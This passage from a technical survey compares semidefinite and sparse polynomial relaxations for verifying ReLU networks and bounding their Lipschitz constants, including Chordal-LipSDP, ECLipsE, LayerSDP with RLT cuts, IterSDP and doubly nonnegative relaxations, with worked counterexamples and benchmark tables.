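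Chordal-LipSDP scaled much better with depth than LipSDP, especially from about 20 layers. At 10 layers or fewer it wasn't necessarily faster, which they attribute to the overhead of creating many small constraints and one large equation. As in their DeepSDP experiments, solving the dual noticeably helped only the undivided program. They also found it useful to rescale the weights to make the problem better conditioned for MOSEK.

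Increasing τ seemed to help even more than splitting. It lowered the computed bound by at least a factor of ten with little extra computation, but the lower values are not proven bounds.

### The counterexample to coupled multipliers

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found a network with two hidden neurons for which LipSDP-Network fails. The network computes

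f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its slope at x = −1 is about 0.93, so no valid κ can be smaller than that. LipSDP-Network nevertheless accepts every κ > 0.

The multiplier for a pair of neurons i and j relies on the inequality

(dᵢ − dⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ) ≥ (dᵢ − dⱼ)²,

where e and d are again the changes in pre-activation and output. In this network both neurons have the same input weight, so e₁ = e₂ and the left-hand side is zero. The inequality would then force d₁ = d₂. Since the output depends only on the difference between the two neurons, f could never change at all. In reality the biases place the neurons at different points on the tanh curve, where they respond differently to the same change.

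Pauli and colleagues also check the inequality directly for ReLUs. Let two pre-activations move from (−1.5, 0) to (0, 1). The outputs change by 0 and 1, and the quadratic expression that should be nonnegative equals −3. (The paper prints −2, but the sign is what matters.)

The error is in the proof of Fazlyab and colleagues' Lemma 1. They first prove a correct result about neurons that all apply the same function. To compare two runs, they then shift each neuron's activation function so that it starts from that neuron's value in the first run. The shifted functions generally differ between neurons, so the result no longer applies.

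The two neurons in the counterexample are next to each other in the list, so Chordal-LipSDP already fails on it at τ = 1. Only τ = 0 gives a valid upper bound in general. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to a revised version, saying that they learned of the counterexample after publication and that their sparsity analysis remains correct. They corrected the claim but kept the parameter, and in the revised abstract they still claim that tuning it gives tighter estimates. Their timings at τ = 0 are unaffected. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses diagonal multipliers to avoid the problem.

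In their Chordal-DeepSDP paper, Xue and colleagues cite the same counterexample as proof that DeepSDP also needs diagonal multipliers. This doesn't follow. DeepSDP describes a single run, so its coupled constraint compares the values zᵢ and zⱼ of two neurons rather than their changes:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ) ≥ (xᵢ − xⱼ)².

If both neurons use the same activation function, these are two points on one curve, and the slope limits make the inequality true. Fazlyab and colleagues started from this correct result. Coupled multipliers are therefore valid in DeepSDP when all neurons share an activation function, contrary to the footnote. The earlier reason for discounting the tighter ellipses at larger β relied on that footnote, so it doesn't hold either.

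### Eliminating one layer at a time

A block tridiagonal matrix also allows a different approach, which Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use to avoid solving for all the multipliers together. They divide the LipSDP inequality by κ², so that the top left block becomes the identity. If we rescale the multipliers by 2/κ² and keep the name Λₖ, block elimination gives

M₀ = I,  Mₖ = Λₖ − ¼ΛₖWₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀΛₖ.

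Each Mₖ is a Schur complement, the matrix that remains for layer k after we eliminate the earlier layers. The large matrix is positive definite exactly when M₁, …, M_L and M_L − W_LᵀW_L/κ² are all positive definite. For given multipliers, the best κ² is the largest eigenvalue of W_L M_L⁻¹W_Lᵀ.

This is a block version of the Cholesky argument behind the decomposition theorem. The term subtracted from Λₖ is the share for the block on {xₖ₋₁, xₖ}, and Mₖ is what remains for the block on {xₖ, xₖ₊₁}. For fixed multipliers, the chain of small conditions is therefore equivalent to the full matrix inequality. Choosing the multipliers is difficult because Mₖ depends nonlinearly on all the earlier ones. Chordal-LipSDP keeps the problem convex by leaving the division of the shared entries to the solver.

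ECLipsE instead fixes the multipliers layer by layer. At layer k it already knows Mₖ₋₁, and it chooses Λₖ to make the largest eigenvalue of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ as small as possible. This is a small SDP whose matrix has side 2nₖ. The faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and needs no SDP. It sets Λₖ = λₖI with

λₖ = 2/σₖ,

where σₖ is the largest eigenvalue of Wₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀ.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that both versions can always find suitable multipliers, so each returns a valid bound. Neither bound can exceed the product of spectral norms. With ECLipsE-Fast's choice, every eigenvalue of Mₖ is at least 1/σₖ, so σₖ₊₁ is at most σₖ‖Wₖ‖². ECLipsE minimises σₖ₊₁ over a set of multipliers that includes this choice, so the same inequality holds for ECLipsE.

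### A scalar network by both routes

Take a network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers and weights w₀ = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. In the original LipSDP inequality, the multipliers 4 and 1 prove the bound κ = 2. The matrix is

| | d₀ | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₀ | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| d₁ | −4 | 8 | −2 |
| d₂ | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Chordal-LipSDP has to divide the middle entry, 8, between two blocks. Giving 4 to each works, and the corresponding quadratic expression is

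4(d₀ − d₁)² + (2d₁ − d₂)².

Each square belongs to one block, so the matrix is positive semidefinite.

In the elimination route, σ₁ = w₀² = 1, so the first multiplier is 2 and M₁ = 2 − 1 = 1. Then σ₂ = w₁²/M₁ = 4, so the second multiplier is 0.5 and M₂ = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The final bound is κ² = w₂²/M₂ = 4, or κ = 2 again. Rescaling the original multipliers 4 and 1 by 2/κ² = 0.5 also gives 2 and 0.5, so both routes give the same proof.

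With one neuron per layer, choosing the multipliers in sequence is always optimal because each Mₖ is a single number, and making it larger can only help the later layers. The product of spectral norms is also 2 here, so this network doesn't show any advantage for LipSDP.

### When the layer-by-layer choice loosens the bound

With wider layers, Mₖ is a matrix, and a choice that looks best at one layer can be bad for the next. Suppose the first hidden layer has two identical neurons, each computing max(x, 0). The second hidden layer applies another ReLU to each, and the output is the first result plus three times the second. For positive x the network computes 4x, so its Lipschitz constant is 4.

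LipSDP-Neuron proves this exactly. In the rescaled form, its first-layer multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, which give the second neuron more weight because the output does. ECLipsE sets these multipliers before it uses the output weights. The two neurons are identical at that stage, so it sets both multipliers to 1, which reduces the largest eigenvalue of W₁M₁⁻¹W₁ᵀ from about 2.67 to 2. Even with the best multipliers for the second layer, it can then prove only κ = √18.

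| Method | Bound on κ |
|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron or Chordal-LipSDP at τ = 0 | 4 |
| ECLipsE | 4.24 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 4.32 |
| Product of spectral norms | 4.47 |

Xu and Sivaranjani acknowledge that ECLipsE gives up global optimality but describe the loss as minor. In this example it is 6%. The loss has no guaranteed bound, so we have to judge its size on larger networks from experiments.

### Speed and accuracy in practice

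Xu and Sivaranjani tested 40 random networks with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer, allowing 15 minutes per computation. At 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. The running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grew linearly with depth, and ECLipsE-Fast was thousands of times faster than LipSDP-Layer. Wherever the LipSDP programs finished, the new bounds were close to theirs.

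ECLipsE can't give a tighter bound than LipSDP-Neuron applied to the whole network, because ECLipsE's multipliers are also feasible in LipSDP-Neuron. Its abstract describes some of its bounds as better than those of earlier methods. ECLipsE can give a tighter bound than LipSDP when users cut a deep network into sub-networks and multiply their Lipschitz bounds, as Fazlyab and colleagues do to save time. With five layers per sub-network, they bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes. Each cut reduces the information about earlier layers to one number, whereas ECLipsE passes on a matrix. On networks with 100 layers, ECLipsE was more accurate and faster overall than LipSDP with sub-networks of 3, 5 or 10 layers.

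Wide layers remain a problem for ECLipsE. For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the computation grows like n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. With 50 layers and a limit of 30 minutes, ECLipsE failed once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds at a width of 1,000. On four trained MNIST networks with three layers and 100 to 400 neurons, all the methods that finished gave very similar bounds. These networks are shallow, so errors from the layer-by-layer choice can build up over only a few layers.

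CPLip, an older method whose running time grows exponentially with depth, gave the most accurate bounds on the smaller random networks. Xue and colleagues had reported that Chordal-LipSDP beat it, but their comparison included invalid values of τ. However, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than CPLip on MNIST networks with five hidden layers, so the ranking may depend on the weights.

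Xu and Sivaranjani left Chordal-LipSDP out of their comparison because it is valid only at τ = 0. But at τ = 0 it computes the LipSDP-Neuron optimum with smaller blocks, so it would have been a natural baseline. Without it, their experiments don't show how much accuracy ECLipsE loses on the deep networks where the undivided program runs out of time.

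## Sparse polynomial relaxations of higher order

The relaxations described so far have a variable for each product of two neuron values but none for longer products. Polynomial optimisation adds variables for longer products, which tightens the bound but makes the matrix far larger, so splitting matters even more. However, a split that leaves the bound unchanged in a relaxation with only products of two can weaken it once longer products are included.

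### Products of more than two values

A polynomial optimisation problem minimises a polynomial subject to polynomial equations and inequalities. The quadratic program for ReLU verification already has this form. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, describe the standard way to relax such problems, a sequence of SDPs that Lasserre proposed in 2001. The SDP of order d starts from the vector of all monomials (products of variables) of degree at most d. For two variables z and x at order two, this vector is

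(1, z, x, z², zx, x²).

The moment matrix represents the average of this vector times its transpose, so its entries represent moments, which are averages of monomials of degree up to 2d. At order one, it is the lifted matrix P.

Higher orders also strengthen the constraints. At order one, a constraint g ≥ 0 only requires the average of g to be nonnegative. At order two, the average of g·p² must also be nonnegative for every linear polynomial p, which is a further semidefinite constraint.

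Each feasible solution of the dual program is a proof that a polynomial f is at least γ. The proof expresses f − γ as a sum of squares, plus each inequality's polynomial times a sum of squares, plus each equation's polynomial times any polynomial, with every term of degree at most 2d. DeepSDP's proofs have this form at order one, with constants as multipliers.

The single ReLU from earlier, with its input z between −4 and 1, shows what polynomial multipliers add. At order one, the relaxation is looser here than the triangle relaxation. At order two, it can prove the triangle's upper line, x ≤ (z + 4)/5. Whenever x(x − z) = 0,

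5(z + 4 − 5x) = (z + 4 − 5x)² + x²(1 − x)² + 7x(1 − x)² + (1 + x)²(z + 4)(1 − z).

The first two terms on the right are squares, the third is x times a square, and the last is the input bound times a square. None of them is negative on a real run of the network, so the left-hand side isn't either. The input bound's multiplier, (1 + x)², changes with x, which order one doesn't allow.

The moment matrix has one row per monomial, so for n variables at order d its side is the binomial coefficient

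C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!).

For the small MNIST network, which has 912 variables, the moment matrix grows from 913 rows at order one to 417,241 at order two and about 127 million at order three.

### One moment matrix for each pair of layers

Correlative sparsity reduces these sizes by grouping variables that interact. Its graph has one vertex per variable instead of one per matrix row, and it joins two variables if they appear in the same term of the objective or in the same constraint. Above order one, variables in the same constraint are joined even if none of its terms contains both, because the constraint's multiplier can contain their product. After a chordal extension, if needed, each maximal clique gets its own moment matrix, which uses only monomials in that clique's variables.

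A ReLU neuron's constraints involve the neuron and the whole previous layer. Newton and Papachristodoulou therefore obtain the same groups as LayerSDP, one for each pair of adjacent layers. They also treat the output as a layer, which adds one more group. The constant 1 is a monomial in every group, so it isn't a vertex.

A network with two inputs and five hidden layers of eight neurons has 42 variables. At order two, the undivided matrix has side 946, while the split gives one block of side 66 and four of side 153. Neighbouring blocks must have the same moments up to degree four for the layer they share, which takes 494 equations per shared layer, compared with 44 at order one.

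Wide layers make this approach impractical. On the small MNIST network, the first group still contains 848 variables, so its order-two block is a 360,825 × 360,825 matrix. Magron and Wang estimate that the sparse relaxations can handle several hundred variables if no group has more than about ten.

### Why the completion argument fails at order two

At order one, the completion theorem implies that splitting by layers gives the same bound as the undivided program, as long as both programs have the same constraints. At any higher order, the split program still gives a safe bound, but Magron and Wang warn that this bound can be lower than the undivided program's at the same order.

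A small example shows the loss. Let a, m and b each lie between −1 and 1, and minimise

f = (1 + m²)a² + 2a + 1 + 2mb + (1 + m²)b².

No term contains both a and b, so the groups are {a, m} and {m, b}. The minimum is 0, at a = −1 and m = b = 0 for instance. The undivided relaxation proves this at order two, because

f = (1 + a + mb)² + (ma − b)².

Expanding the first square gives the term 2amb, and expanding the second gives −2amb, so the two terms cancel. A sparse proof can't use either square, because each of its squares may contain variables from only one group.

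A sparse proof that f ≥ γ has to write f − γ as p(a, m) + q(m, b), with neither part negative on the permitted range. Since f has no term in both a and b, p must equal (1 + m²)a² + 2a + c(m) for some polynomial c. Minimising p over a and q over b then gives

1/(1 + m²) ≤ c(m) ≤ 1/(1 + m²) − γ.

For γ = 0, c would have to equal 1/(1 + m²), which isn't a polynomial. The sparse relaxation therefore can't prove the exact minimum at any order. At order two, c has degree at most four, and the best polynomial of that degree limits the bound to about −0.015. At order three, the limit is about −0.0025.

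The completion theorem still applies to the blocks as ordinary matrices, but the completed matrix may not be a valid moment matrix. At order one, each missing entry stands for a different product, so any value that makes the matrix positive semidefinite is valid. At order two, the moment of amb appears both in row a, column mb and in row am, column b. These two entries must be equal, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The monomial ab also has a row in the undivided matrix but belongs to neither block. Magron and Wang attribute the loss to the pattern of repeated entries, known as Hankel structure.

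The loss doesn't always occur. In a six-variable example from their book, the undivided relaxation gives 20.755 at order one, and both the undivided and sparse relaxations give 20.8608 at order two. The sparse relaxation needs 155 equality constraints at order two instead of 210, and would need 448 instead of 924 at order three. The sparse order-two bound on the layer groups can't be lower than the undivided order-one bound with the same constraints, because each order-two block contains the corresponding order-one block.

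### What happens as the order grows

The sparse bounds never fall as the order increases, and they converge to the exact minimum under these conditions:

- The objective is a sum of polynomials that each involve one group, and every constraint involves only one group.
- The groups have the running-intersection property.
- For each group, the constraints include an explicit upper limit on the sum of its squared variables.

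Magron and Wang credit the sparse relaxations to Waki and colleagues (2006) and the convergence proof to Lasserre (2006), who added the limits on the squares.

The proof uses probability distributions instead of matrix completion. In the limit, each block describes an actual probability distribution over its group, and neighbouring blocks give the same distribution for the variables they share. We can draw the shared variables first, then draw the rest of each group independently given those values. The running-intersection property lets us continue from group to group until we have a distribution over all the variables. In the example with a, m and b, convergence is possible because polynomials of high enough degree can approximate 1/(1 + m²) as closely as we like.

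A ReLU network with bounded inputs can meet all three conditions. The layers form a chain, and the bounds on the neurons imply limits on the sums of squares, which we can add as explicit constraints. But we can't tell from the theorem which order is high enough, and for most networks even the order-two relaxation is too large to solve.

### Tests on small random networks

Newton and Papachristodoulou built a verifier called NNSparsePsatz on these ideas. Its name refers to the Positivstellensatz, a theorem that characterises when a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution. In their program, cᵀy is a linear function of the output. They minimise γ subject to

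γ − cᵀy − Σ tⱼhⱼ − Σ sᵢgᵢ being a sum of squares,

where the hⱼ = 0 and gᵢ ≥ 0 describe the input set and the network. Each sᵢ is a sum of squares, and each tⱼ is any polynomial. A feasible γ is then an upper bound on cᵀy.

The method covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The ReLU constraints are exact. Sigmoid and tanh aren't piecewise polynomial, so the program encloses each curve between straight lines. It uses two sectors, which fit the curve more closely than one but double the number of these inequalities. Raising the order can't make the bound exact for sigmoid and tanh, because the constraints themselves allow values off the curve.

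The verifier also uses term sparsity, which splits the blocks further by leaving out products of monomials that seem unnecessary. This saves time but can loosen the bound again.

All the test networks had random Gaussian weights. Newton and Papachristodoulou solved the SDPs with MOSEK on a four-core machine with 16 GB of memory. They compared two settings, one with multipliers of the lowest possible degree (usually constants) and one with quadratic multipliers, which corresponds to order two. They also tested α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier that uses linear bounds, and DeepPoly, a faster but looser method. The table lists solving times in seconds for networks with two inputs and two outputs.

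| Network | Quadratic multipliers | Lowest degree | α-β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 layers of 8 | 688 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | too expensive | 71.0 | 38.9 | 0.05 |
| Tanh, 12 layers of 5 | 462 | 2.0 | 208 | 0.2 |

On the ReLU network, quadratic multipliers gave nearly optimal bounds on the output set. The lowest-degree setting matched the bounds of DeepSDP (3.9 seconds) and LayerSDP (15.5 seconds). The tighter bounds took about 200 times as long as the order-one bounds. On the sigmoid network, even the lowest-degree setting was more accurate than the two linear methods. Quadratic multipliers were intractable there, which is consistent with the block sizes. Before term sparsity is applied, two layers of 25 neurons give a block of side 1,326 at order two, compared with 51 at order one.

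They also measured how solving time grows with depth, using networks with one input, one output and two neurons per layer. For ReLU networks, the sparse method scaled much better at its lowest-degree setting than DeepSDP, LayerSDP and the same method without sparsity. With quadratic multipliers, it scaled about as well as DeepSDP and LayerSDP. In a second test, with 100 layers, the version without sparsity exceeded the time limit once the ReLU layers had more than two neurons.

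According to the abstract, the framework can improve both solving time and accuracy. On ReLU networks these gains come from different settings, since the fast one is no more accurate than DeepSDP and the accurate one is much slower. In the tests, sparsity does make the order-two relaxation usable on very narrow networks.

### The trade-off for Lipschitz bounds

Researchers have also used polynomial optimisation to compute Lipschitz bounds. LipSDP measures input changes by Euclidean distance, while the polynomial optimisation experiments use the largest change in any coordinate, which matches the per-pixel limits of robustness tests. With this measure, the Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a ReLU network, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and ReLU slopes, so it is a polynomial in the slopes.

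LiPopt (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, 2020) relaxes this problem to a sequence of linear programs instead of SDPs. It uses sparse connections between neurons to make these programs smaller and only requires each slope u to lie between 0 and 1. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) uses SDPs and describes the slope exactly, with u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0 for a pre-activation z.

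Ordinary correlative sparsity leaves the blocks too large. With one hidden layer and 784 inputs, each group contains a slope and all the inputs, so an order-two block has side 309,291. Chen and colleagues therefore give every pre-activation its own variable and treat the equations z = Ax + b, where A and b are the layer's weights and biases, as exceptions to the sparsity pattern. The remaining constraints involve groups of only two variables, whose order-two blocks have side 6. One undivided order-one matrix covers all the variables and enforces the equations for z at the lowest order. This scheme, called HR-2, falls between the full relaxations of order one and order two.

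Magron and Wang report the following bounds and solving times for random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons. The weights lie in a band around the diagonal of the matrix, and a wider band means more connections. The largest gradient found by sampling 50,000 inputs gives a lower limit on the true constant.

| Band | Lower limit | HR-2 | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
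| Narrowest | 1.05 | 1.45 in 3.1 s | 1.55 in 2.4 s | 1.43 in 128 s |
| Widest | 1.86 | 2.68 in 9.8 s | 4.68 in 71 s | out of memory |

LiPopt is competitive when the weights are sparse, but it becomes less accurate and slower as the network gains connections. On one network with two hidden layers, the order-one version of Chen and colleagues' scheme gave a bound of 1.16 in 166 seconds. LiPopt gave 1.68 in about 5 seconds at degree 3, and 0.85 in almost eight hours at degree 4.

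The largest test used a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, on which LiPopt ran out of memory even at degree 3. The ordinary order-one relaxation gave a global bound of 17.85 in 2,869 seconds, and HR-2, which partially uses order two, lowered it to 14.56 in 12,246 seconds. For inputs within 0.1 of a given image, HR-2 lowered the bound from 16.07 to 12.70 but took about five times as long. Sampling gave lower bounds of 9.69 and 8.20 on the global and local constants, so HR-2 closed between a third and a half of the gap between the order-one bounds and these lower bounds.

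## Constraints and architectures that break the equivalence

Splitting the matrix by layers leaves the bound unchanged only if the entries used by every constraint lie inside the blocks. Verifiers often need more constraints, to tighten the bound or to handle networks that aren't a plain chain of layers. Some of these fit the existing blocks. For the rest, a verifier must either enlarge the blocks, which slows the solver, or keep them small and risk a looser bound.

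### Cuts within two adjacent layers

The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) multiplies two valid inequalities and replaces each product of neuron values with its entry in the lifted matrix P. For example, if x ≥ 0 and y ≤ u, then xy ≤ ux, which becomes P[xy] ≤ uP[x]. Every actual run of the network satisfies such a cut, but solutions of the relaxation that correspond to no run may violate it.

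In 2022, Lan and colleagues added cuts of this kind to LayerSDP to get RLT-SDP. They multiply the bounds of two neurons in adjacent layers, which gives three inequalities per pair. For two neurons in the same layer, they multiply one neuron by the other's upper bound or triangle line. Each product lies inside a layer block, so the split remains lossless.

The cuts slow down solving because there are so many of them. On the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the full set has 772,464 inequalities for the first block and 20,352 for the second. RLT-SDP therefore uses only some of the cuts between adjacent layers, starting with the pairs that have the largest weights. These cuts add no edges even to the original sparsity graph, because the ReLU equations already use the same entries. The full set would also multiply pairs of pixels, which would stop software from dividing the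 first block further.

Leaving out the same-layer cuts can loosen the bound. Take the earlier network with p = max(a, 0), q = max(−a, 0) and r = max(p + q − 1, 0), where a lies between −1 and 1. The true value of r is always 0, but LayerSDP allows a mean of up to 0.207, and the cuts between adjacent layers don't change this. Now multiply p's triangle line, p ≤ (a + 1)/2, by q. Since aq = −q², this gives

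pq ≤ (q − q²)/2,

and q's triangle line gives the same with p and q exchanged. As before, let M be the sum of the means of p and q, and S the sum of their second moments, which is at most M. Adding the two cuts gives |p + q|² ≤ (M + S)/2 ≤ M, so the mean of r is at most

½(M − 1 + √(1 − M)) ≤ 1/8.

The bound on the margin 0.3 − r therefore rises from 0.093 to at least 0.175.

Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, concluded that RLT would only add computing time. But they considered only multiplying a single neuron's inequality x ≥ z by itself. The result, (x − z)² ≥ 0, already follows from positive semidefiniteness.

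Lan and colleagues omit the products of the constraints x ≥ z for all pairs of neurons in a layer for the same reason, but the reason fails when the two neurons differ. In the example, (p − a)(q + a) is 0 on every real run, but it is about −0.19 in a solution that attains LayerSDP's bound. Requiring this product to be nonnegative would by itself raise the margin bound to at least 0.175.

### One nonlinear constraint per block

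The next method from Lan and colleagues, IterSDP (2023), adds one equation to each block:

vᵢᵀ(Pᵢ − pᵢpᵢᵀ)vᵢ = 0.

Here pᵢ is the first column of Pᵢ, and vᵢ is a fixed vector built from the strictly active neurons and, in the last block, the objective. The equation means that one weighted sum of the block's neuron values has zero variance. Real runs of the network satisfy it because their blocks have rank one. The equation uses only entries of one block, and the completion argument doesn't need convexity, so the split remains lossless. However, it isn't convex, so an SDP can't include it directly.

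IterSDP avoids this by solving a sequence of SDPs, each about as large as LayerSDP. It starts from LayerSDP's bound, δ, and minimises the average squared distance between the margin and δ, plus penalties for variance in the earlier blocks. For the real run with the smallest margin γ\*, the penalties are zero and the objective is (γ\* − δ)². The relaxed minimum is at most this value, so adding its square root to δ gives a new lower bound on γ\*. The method repeats this with the new δ, and stops early if it proves robustness.

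### Accuracy and time with the extra constraints

The table combines results from the two papers, each on the first 100 MNIST test images. It gives verified accuracy, with seconds per image in brackets. The 8×1024 networks have seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and the last number in their names is both the training and the test radius.

| Network | LayerSDP, 2022 | RLT-SDP | LayerSDP, 2023 | IterSDP |
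|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 91% (2,164) | 94% (3,622) | 91% (1,866) | 92% (2,471) |
| MLP-LP | 80% (145) | 80% (159) | 80% (145) | 80% (203) |
| MLP-SDP | 84% (4,373) | 84% (11,141) | 84% (6,643) | 84% (10,612) |
| 6×100 | 75% (1,900) | 90% (3,297) | 75% (1,414) | 83% (3,749) |
| 9×100 | 35% (7,119) | 70% (10,800) | 35% (446) | 47% (625) |
| 6×200 | not tested | not tested | 92% (3,180) | 94% (5,597) |
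| 8×1024-0.1 | no figure (2,932) | 82% (5,883) | 83% (1,883) | 86% (2,509) |
| 8×1024-0.3 | no figure (469) | 26% (761) | 28% (404) | 33% (817) |

RLT-SDP used at most 20% of the cuts between adjacent layers and took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as LayerSDP. The cuts helped most on 9×100, where they doubled the verified accuracy. This fits separate tests on random networks with 4 to 10 hidden layers, in which the cuts tightened the bound more as depth increased. In those tests, the first 20% of the cuts gave most of the improvement. The 2022 times are rough because they come from runs on only five images per network, with looser preliminary bounds than those used for the accuracies in the first five rows.

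IterSDP is guaranteed to be tighter than RLT-SDP only if it includes the same cuts. Lan and colleagues write that it is always tighter because it can include these cuts, but the auxiliary program in their paper doesn't contain them. IterSDP's verification rates were lower than those published for RLT-SDP on MLP-Adv, 6×100 and 9×100, though the comparison isn't exact because the two papers used different preliminary bounds.

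The RLT-SDP abstract reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on a network of roughly 10,000 neurons. The 0% is the triangle LP's result. The same table lists 80% for plain interval arithmetic on that network, a figure from earlier work, although the 2023 paper's own run of interval arithmetic gave only 10%. LayerSDP reached 83% in 2023 without any RLT cuts, so the cuts may contribute little on this network.

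The programs for the 8×1024 networks were almost certainly solvable only because many neurons were inactive and could be pruned. Without pruning, most blocks would have 2,049 rows, and each shared layer would need 525,824 overlap equations. The results therefore don't show that the split works for wide layers in general.

The 2022 times also support the earlier suspicion that software accounted for much of LayerSDP's original speed-up. LayerSDP took 160 seconds on MLP-Adv when Batten and colleagues used the SparseCoLO routine and automatic conversion. It took 2,164 seconds when Lan and colleagues solved the split program directly, without either, though the machines and preliminary bounds also differed.

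### Cuts that link distant layers

A cut that multiplies neurons from distant layers closes a cycle, as DeepSDP's input–output products do, and the same remedy applies. For example, if a network has six hidden layers of 100 neurons and a cut multiplies whole layers 1 and 6, joining layer 1 to all the others replaces five blocks of side 201 with four of side 301. If the cut involves only one neuron from layer 6, adding that neuron to the earlier blocks is enough, and each grows by only one row and column. A few products of distant neurons therefore enlarge the blocks only slightly, but cuts between all pairs of layers prevent the relaxation from being split at all.

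Ma and Sojoudi's own method adds such cuts. It solves the undivided SDP, then uses the eigenvectors of the solution's covariance matrix to find a direction φ in which the solution has a large variance. A real run of the network has no variance in any direction, so the method restricts the variance along φ, approximating the nonconvex constraint with straight lines. An eigenvector usually has a nonzero entry for every neuron, so the cut uses every entry of the matrix and makes the sparsity graph complete.

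Eigenvector cuts can be added without merging the blocks, because each cut involves only the mean and second moment of one number, φᵀx. For each cut, every block can have one extra row for the part of this sum that comes from the layers so far. The overlap constraints then require the next block's row to match the updated sum. The rotation argument for completing a matrix still works because neighbouring blocks have the same inner products for everything they share.

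*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio) also adds linear constraints based on eigenvectors. It combines them with branch-and-bound, which divides the problem into cases and can close the remaining gap.

### Requiring every product to be nonnegative

The tightest formulation needs information about every pair of neurons. Brown and colleagues represent each neuron by two nonnegative numbers, λ⁺ = x and λ⁻ = x − z, so the ReLU equation becomes λ⁺λ⁻ = 0. They lift these numbers and the slack variables for the inequalities into a matrix, and include the network's linear equations and their squares as constraints. They also require the lifted matrix to be completely positive, which means it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ where every v has nonnegative entries.

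This program is exact. An equation and its square together force each vector v to satisfy the equation, up to scaling. The products λ⁺λ⁻ are nonnegative and sum to zero across the vectors, so each is zero. Every vector therefore describes an actual run of the network, which rules out the cancellation between vectors that loosens the ordinary SDP.

Complete positivity is too hard to enforce, because even testing a matrix for it is NP-hard. The doubly nonnegative relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. The two conditions are equivalent for matrices with at most four rows, but the relaxation is looser for larger ones. It still implies every RLT product of the inequalities it includes, for distant layers as well as adjacent ones.

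Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10 neurons. It was often exact, while the original SDP, DeepSDP and LayerSDP typically had errors orders of magnitude larger. When they removed the entrywise nonnegativity constraint, the relative error rose to between 243 and 51,000. The increase would be smaller in a practical verifier, because the reduced program also lacked neuron bounds and triangle cuts, which would have limited the error.

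In *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026), a low-rank method for the same relaxation matched the exact optimum in 95% of verification instances across 100 networks.

DeepSDP's coupled multipliers supply part of this nonnegativity. For neurons i and j, the coupled constraint reduces to

λᵢ⁺λⱼ⁻ + λⱼ⁺λᵢ⁻ ≥ 0.

The parameter β in Chordal-DeepSDP therefore adds some of the missing constraints for nearby neurons, at the price of larger blocks.

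### Nonnegative blocks with a negative completion

Requiring every entry to be nonnegative uses every entry, so the layer split no longer meets the checklist. Four unit vectors in a plane, at angles of −50°, 0°, 30° and 80°, show what can go wrong. Their inner products are the cosines of the angles between them:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.17 | ? |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
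| 3 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | ? | 0.17 | 0.64 | 1 |

The blocks on {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are positive semidefinite, have no negative entries and agree on their overlap. Vectors 2 and 3 span the plane, and each block fixes the position of its third vector in that plane. The only positive semidefinite completion therefore has cos 130° ≈ −0.64 in the missing entry (1, 4). A split program accepts these blocks, but a doubly nonnegative program on the whole matrix rejects them because that entry is negative.

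*Doubly nonnegative relaxations are equivalent to completely positive reformulations* states a 1998 theorem by Drew and Johnson that a nonnegative completion is guaranteed to exist if and only if the graph is chordal and any two maximal cliques share at most one vertex. On such graphs, a doubly nonnegative program splits without loss.

The theorem applies only if different blocks have no neurons in common, because every block already shares the constant 1. Layered networks never meet this condition, since neighbouring blocks share at least one neuron.

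Later results cover other patterns. *The cycle completable graphs for the completely positive and doubly nonnegative completion* studies when missing entries on a cycle have a nonnegative completion. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Tight Conic Relaxations for Rank-one Doubly Nonnegative Matrix Completion*, treat patterns whose parts are cycles and single edges. Fully connected layers don't have either pattern.

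A verifier can still require nonnegativity only inside the blocks. The resulting bound is safe and at least as tight as the one the same split gives without nonnegativity, but it may be looser than the full doubly nonnegative bound. If the completion formula, applied to an optimal set of blocks, produces a matrix with no negative entries, the block bound equals the full bound on that problem. A negative entry is inconclusive, because a different completion might be nonnegative.

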